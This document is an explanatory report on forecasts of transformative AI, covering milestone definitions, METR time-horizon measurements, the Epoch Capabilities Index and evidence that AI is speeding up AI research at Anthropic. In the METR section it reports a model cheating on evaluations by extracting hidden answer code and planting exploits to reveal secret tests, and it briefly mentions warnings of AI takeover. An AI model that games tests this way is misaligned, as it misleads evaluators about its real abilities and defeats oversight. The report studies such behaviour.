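# Timelines to Transformative AI and Whether Extinction Risk Is Near-Term

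## What do "transformative AI", "timelines" and "extinction risk" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A "timeline" is an estimate of when it will arrive. Researchers, forecasters and the companies that build AI disagree about when that will be and how it will affect people. "Extinction risk" is the probability that every human dies, and some people who expect powerful AI soon also think this probability is well above zero.

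Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive vary widely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) The philosopher Toby Ord reported in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, traced much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. It also found that people with similar training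 often still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

### The milestones

The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He meant AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on the AI's consequences and leaves open which abilities cause them. A system could qualify by doing all the work of human scientists on some world-changing technology, or by being able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, at a similar cost. AI used for surveillance or autonomous weapons could also qualify if it reshaped society that much.

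Readers tend to underestimate how large a change this definition requires. Consultants were writing years ago that AI was transforming business, and some compared it with electricity, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) judged such effects to be far short of Karnofsky's standard. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and suspected that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" was part of the reason.

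The other milestones describe what a system can do. The least demanding is the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, describes it in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather give up its human software engineers than AI help with coding. Such an AI only has to be good at coding. The group's next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

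AGI is a broader and vaguer term. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project avoids the term and tracks "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The strictest definition here comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel. It requires AGI to be on sale, to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as the human. Ord mentions a looser use of the term in a February 2026 *Nature* article, which argued that the AI of the time already counted as AGI.

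Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

From weakest to strongest, the order is Automated Coder, transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence, though the place of transformative AI is the least certain. Karnofsky meant the term to be less restrictive than AGI, because a system could change the world through a few fields, such as science, while remaining poor at others. But an AGI that its owner kept locked in a data centre would transform very little for the time being.

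### Why people who agree give different dates

That locked-up AGI illustrates the difference between capability and deployment. A capability exists once one system has it, probably inside the company that trained it. Deployment comes when people use the system widely, and measurable effects on wages, productivity or the balance of military power may come later. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, and they may even agree about every benchmark result between now and then.

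Researchers disagree about how long the gap lasts. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first installations. But software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own roll-out, so the factory precedent gives at best a rough upper estimate.

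Forecast dates also depend on exact definitions and conditions. In one survey of AI researchers, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years between two similar-sounding milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the year in which more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, which adds the time needed to reach agreement to the time needed to build AGI. The AI Futures Project's conditions favour earlier dates, since it assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's median expert says 2050 for AGI. Definitions and conditions account for part of that gap, but hardly all of it. The panel also answered in April and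 May 2026, half a year before the evidence that led Lifland's group to change its forecast.

The date that matters depends on the concern. Someone planning for unemployment can watch AI being deployed and adjust, but someone worried about a dangerous system has to consider when the first copy is built, because it could do harm from inside the laboratory.

### A timeline is a distribution

Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined milestone is reached, so a single year summarizes it poorly. For AI, these distributions usually peak in the near future and have a long tail of later dates. For example, in December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085.

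In a distribution with that shape, the most likely year differs from the median. Ord uses the forecast for TED-AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, held in early 2026. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the distribution ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (His dates have since moved earlier.) *AI 2027* also led to confusion between the most likely year and the median. Its title used the single year that Kokotajlo and colleagues thought most likely when they published it, but their medians were later, and they eventually had to explain this in a note on the site.

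Forecasts with the same median can also differ in the part that matters most for safety. Suppose that in December 2026 two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both give even odds that some dangerous level of AI will arrive by the end of 2032. Ada gives a 5% chance that it will arrive within the next two years, and Ben gives 25%. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that safeguards against such a system take two years to build, and that the chance of disaster is 20% if the AI arrives before the safeguards and 2% if it arrives after.

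| | 2027–2028 | 2029–2032 | After 2032 | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 45% | 50% | 2.9% |
| Ben | 25% | 25% | 50% | 6.5% |

Ada's total is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. Ben's is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 2% = 6.5%, more than twice as high. About three-quarters of Ben's total comes from the chance that the AI arrives in those two years, even though he expects it not to. The totals don't depend on the median they share, so if Ada moved hers to 2045 and kept her 5%, her total would still be 2.9%.

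All of this assumes that people use the extra time well. If safeguards never get built however long the wait, or if a later arrival is more dangerous for some other reason, the early tail no longer deserves special weight. But where preparation does help, a small early probability can deserve a lot of attention. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI", its term for systems at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, gave this about 6%, which it called very unlikely but still high enough to be very concerning. Ord compares the position to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor should not plan on there being no eruption just because that is more likely.

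Forecasters distinguish timelines from takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from an organisation that measures AI abilities, covers only the time until an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, not the time from there to superintelligence. A later AGI can still lead to earlier superintelligence if takeoff is faster. If AGI arrives in 2028 and takes ten years to become superintelligence, superintelligence arrives in 2038. If AGI arrives at the start of 2035 and takes six months, superintelligence arrives in mid-2035, about three years sooner, and people have far less time to notice that something is wrong. Kokotajlo suspects that later arrival may go with faster takeoff, because so much more computing hardware will exist by then, although the AI Futures Project's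 own model has the opposite correlation.

Treating the two as the same leads to bad inferences. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) criticized reactions to the autumn's news about AI research for doing this. He argued that evidence that AI is automating AI research does not show that automated researchers could then quickly match experts in every other field, where progress may have to wait for data.

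### Extinction and other disasters

Extinction is a much stricter standard than catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than a tenth of the people alive at its start. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths, but it could leave more than seven billion survivors. The survey also asked about a smaller "major harm event", in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this smaller event a 62% chance by 2050. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a global catastrophe a 5% chance by the same year. Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk, but the second limits it, because a consistent forecaster cannot give sudden extinction a higher probability than the sudden death of a tenth of the population.

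An existential catastrophe is any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so the term covers more than extinction. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. It might lead to extinction, but forecasting it is not the same as forecasting extinction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. Whether people would survive such a takeover is a separate question. Extinction could also happen while people still control AI, for instance if a group used an obedient AI to design a pathogen.

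### Three senses of "near-term"

People who argue over whether extinction from AI is a near-term risk often mean different things by "near-term". The plainest meaning is "soon", say within ten years, and whether the risk is near-term in that sense depends on timelines.

A risk can also be near-term because it threatens people who are already alive. By that standard, the risk is near-term even on slow forecasts. The middle half of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast for AGI runs from 2039 to 2065, and a child who is ten today will be 49 in 2065.

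Some risks also need decisions now, whatever their date, because of how long it takes to prepare for them. If a dam will fail in thirty years and a replacement takes thirty years to build, the decision is needed today. A danger due next week needs no decision if nobody can do anything about it. Ord thinks much of the useful work on AI, such as founding a research field or building an institution, takes years to produce results, and that the uncertainty about dates will probably last until the events happen. Someone whose median estimate is 2050 could accept that argument.

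### From Good's argument to the dates of 2026

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines might take over their own improvement. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Gizmodo), provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would be fast enough to be an explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress could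 be slow. Good also expected that building the machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought.

Dates came later, mostly from comparing computers with brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds by 2028 since 2001. These forecasts were unusually early. In 2016 Karnofsky said only that there was at least a 10% chance within twenty years. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, gave a median of 2050, while the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 2070.

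By early 2026 the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved to about 2033, though it used a definition with a lower bar than many. Ord credits the policy researcher Helen Toner with observing that "short" timelines used to mean ten to twenty years, which is now roughly what people mean by "long" ones. However, at the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it had improved its model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected somewhat faster progress. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately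 slowed down. Tadepalli replied less than two weeks later that people were changing their minds too quickly.

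## How fast are AI abilities growing?

Much of the disagreement over dates is about how to read one chart, METR's plot of "time horizons". An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The best systems' time horizons grew from a few minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. They now double roughly every four months, compared with every seven in METR's first estimate. However, the trend mostly covers software tasks that a computer can grade, and the newest figures are the least certain.

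### How METR measures a time horizon

Test scores are hard to compare across years, because a test stops separating AI models once the best of them get nearly everything right. METR instead measures a model by how long people take to do the tasks it can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of which would take a person more than a workday. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can check the result.

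METR starts by timing people, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its measurements. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) METR then runs the AI on every task six times, and reviewers go through suspicious runs to see whether the AI cheated. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures:

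$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time people need for the task, $h$ is the AI's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of $t$ to $h$ matters, so going from one-hour to two-hour tasks lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

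If an AI has a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the curve predicts an 80% chance of success on half-hour tasks and a 20% chance on eight-hour tasks. Its "80% time horizon" is therefore half an hour.

People often misread these numbers. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes people, not how long the AI can work alone. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. Someone who already knows it would usually be quicker, so METR compares its tasks to what a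 new hire or a freelancer could do. Grouping short tasks together doesn't make them a long one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised these estimates in January 2026, expanding the set of tasks to 228 and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, a little over four months, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. Over the whole period since 2019, it was 196 days, although METR reused its old figures for the earliest models.

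Some of that speed came from the choice of tasks. The old task set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new one lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the growth trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones but considers the new set better overall.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest revision on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The exponential trend continued, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information.

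The table shows how much models have improved. The first five rows are from METR's January release. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
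| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from the second half of 2026, Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week.

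The intervals widen quickly towards the bottom. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end, a gap equal to 13 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. But in January she had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by March she already thought this was much too low.

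The intervals are wide partly because METR has timed few people on long tasks. In the January set, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. Timing is slow and expensive when each attempt takes a professional more than a day, and the problem gets worse as models improve because testing them requires longer tasks.

The tasks have also become too easy. If an AI passes nearly all of them, the data can't show how long a task must be before its success rate falls to half. In May 2026 METR began warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't establish one. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic. It still thought Mythos 5 probably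 couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success.

In another June evaluation, METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. An evaluator can count a cheated run as a failure, count it as a success or discard it, but none of these is clearly right because the run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

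### How far the errors matter

Outside analysts have checked whether the trend holds up despite these problems. In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's calculation, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, since METR's averages include only those who finished.

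The doubling time should be more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it grows or shrinks with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR could have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, an average professional would need even longer for the hard tasks than METR estimates, and horizons would be growing faster than its chart shows.

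The method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which may not hold. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

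Models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it probably makes the trend since 2023 look somewhat steeper, but it can't explain the growth after that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, a doubling every 3.3 months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months, still shorter than seven months.

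The 80% horizons give a better reason for doubt. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, noticed that after o3 the 80% horizon seemed to return to its older, slower trend while the 50% horizon kept climbing. In the formula, this means $\beta$ was falling, because models were managing some very long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones. The difference could also be noise in the latest 50% estimates, and METR describes the two trends as very similar. The 80% figure matters more to anyone who wants to hand work to an AI without checking all of it. METR has never published a 99% horizon, which would need many more tasks and almost no errors in them.

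### What the doubling times imply

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast. The horizons below show growth at each of the two rates from a starting point of 16 hours, which was roughly Mythos Preview's horizon in April 2026. A working week is counted as 40 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Time after April 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
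|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 161 hours (4 weeks) | 52 hours (just over a week) |
| 2 years | 1,625 hours (41 weeks) | 172 hours (4 weeks) |
| 3 years | 16,384 hours (8 years) | 565 hours (14 weeks) |

The horizon reaches a working year after 25 months at the faster rate, in spring 2028, and after 49 months at the slower rate, in spring 2030. An error in the starting point matters less than the growth rate. If the April estimate of 16 hours is off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the date moves by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

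Nobody knows whether either rate will last. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 largely to reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for correct answers. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it took up a large share, the analysis argued, growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps back to one doubling every seven months. The 3.6-month doubling time reported for November shows no such slowdown so far. The analysis also allowed that growth could speed up if AI began to help much with AI research.

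The meaning of an eight-year horizon is also unclear. People rarely do eight-year projects alone from written instructions, and they get feedback and change their goals along the way. METR could hardly hire professionals to spend eight years on a task to set a baseline.

### Has progress sped up?

A second measure covers a wider range of abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test and 60% on a hard one may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model gets one number for its ability, $\theta$, and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty $b$ and a slope $a$ that sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

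$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

which is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's method. A computer then searches for the set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through others that overlap with both. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

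In the second half of 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. The results varied by field. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning steady progress (for METR's horizon, a constant doubling time). Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer,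 and one for all other models. A third was a line with one bend, placed at whatever date fitted best. The other five got steeper over time, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that goes to infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can nearly always match past data better than a straight line, even if it is only fitting noise. Epoch therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to results up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later results. It then added one more result, fitted the curve again, and repeated this to the end of the data. The main score was the average size of the errors over the six months after each fit. Epoch also tried four ways of preparing the data, such as counting only record-breaking models or only the main releases of three large companies, and the broad conclusions stayed the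 same.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. For these three, the two-line version predicted best overall, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computing power spent on each answer, and step-by-step reasoning itself all came at about the same time in 2024, so the data can't separate their effects.

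A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best. That benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

The two-line version implies that the rate of progress rose once and then held steady, while the upward curves imply that it keeps rising, which would mean reaching the milestones much sooner. Several of the curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch couldn't say which is right. A rough check on the ECI favours the steady rate. The index rose 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 16 more in the next year or so, between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which looks like a similar pace.

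Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claiming AI progress is speeding up requires a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. No measure of AI ability has this property, and stretching or squeezing the scale can turn a bending line into a straight one. Fithian's flat stretch is a real example of such unevenness. The objection makes the exact shape of the curves hard to interpret. It weakens the finding of a break in 2024 less, because three differently built scales would all have to be distorted at the scores that models happened to have reached that year. However, the three scales are not fully independent, since they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

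### Tasks that a computer can't mark

Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Automatic checking also makes them convenient for benchmarks, so the trend lines may come from the kind of work where AI improves fastest. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's tasks as extremely unrealistic, partly because they are scored automatically. METR's own paper lists this as a limitation. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks and scores substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

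METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also states that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are consistent only if a design can meet the bar without being useful, or if "borderline" is a generous rating.

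Either way, the models improved over the year, but verbal grades like these can't give a doubling time, so they don't show whether judgement is improving as fast as coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised that models did worse on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

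Results on real office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two models at the top of the ECI.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the popular charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He found that the 80% horizons others had extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI published for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. The ratios don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because they partly reflect differences between the kinds of task, and the benchmark horizons are projections. The slower growth is stronger evidence against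 the extrapolations, though four months is a short period over which to judge a trend.

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He found almost no kind of task on which AI isn't improving rapidly, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check ones. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work when feedback is slow or vague, but take longer. He also argues that some of what models learn from checkable tasks carries over to the rest. If he is right, a chart based on software runs a few years ahead of AI's abilities in general. If little carries over, the gap could keep growing, and a year-long horizon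 on METR's tasks would be weak evidence of whether an AI can choose a research question worth a year of work.

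## Is AI speeding up AI research, and could that feed on itself?

AI research consists largely of writing software and running experiments, so AI that is good at software could speed it up early. This has probably happened at Anthropic, where outside evaluators estimated in November 2026 that models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026. Whether AI's help could make progress feed on itself depends mainly on how quickly new improvements get harder to find, and estimates of that are poor.

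### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave the evaluators access to data on its unreleased models, computing power, staffing and use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the evaluators worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

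The main public figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. So the scores alone are compatible with almost no acceleration. Most of the team still settled on "about twice", partly because of evidence it couldn't publish, and said that 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

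Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that if the graph showed only public models, a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models could explain it, with the same pace before and after. That explanation is hard to maintain once unreleased models are included, but a jump combined with a smaller change of pace still fits. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph that way and got a pace 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic ran at about 1.5 times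 its old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice its old pace only recently.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

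Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic had a stake in the outcome too, though it isn't obvious which answer would have suited it better. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that same month, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down.

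### How much of it is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace rose to 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.7 times, because 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7.

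One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI, and dprkay noticed that one researcher favored a non-AI explanation that Anthropic had redacted. METR also found that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers reported "signs of life".

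The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong. nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration in ECI scores came from OpenAI, whose pace roughly doubled, while Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Hardly anyone credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. On this view, Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, and the industry as a whole has sped up only once.

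The estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives this some support, and METR thought other causes mattered in late 2025. METR claims that the cause changed during the following year, but its reasons are redacted. If a new training method were the cause, the pace would be faster but steady, whereas help from ever-better AI should keep raising the pace unless improvements get harder to find just as fast.

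### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, commits the company to treating a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a warning sign. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), this applies if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

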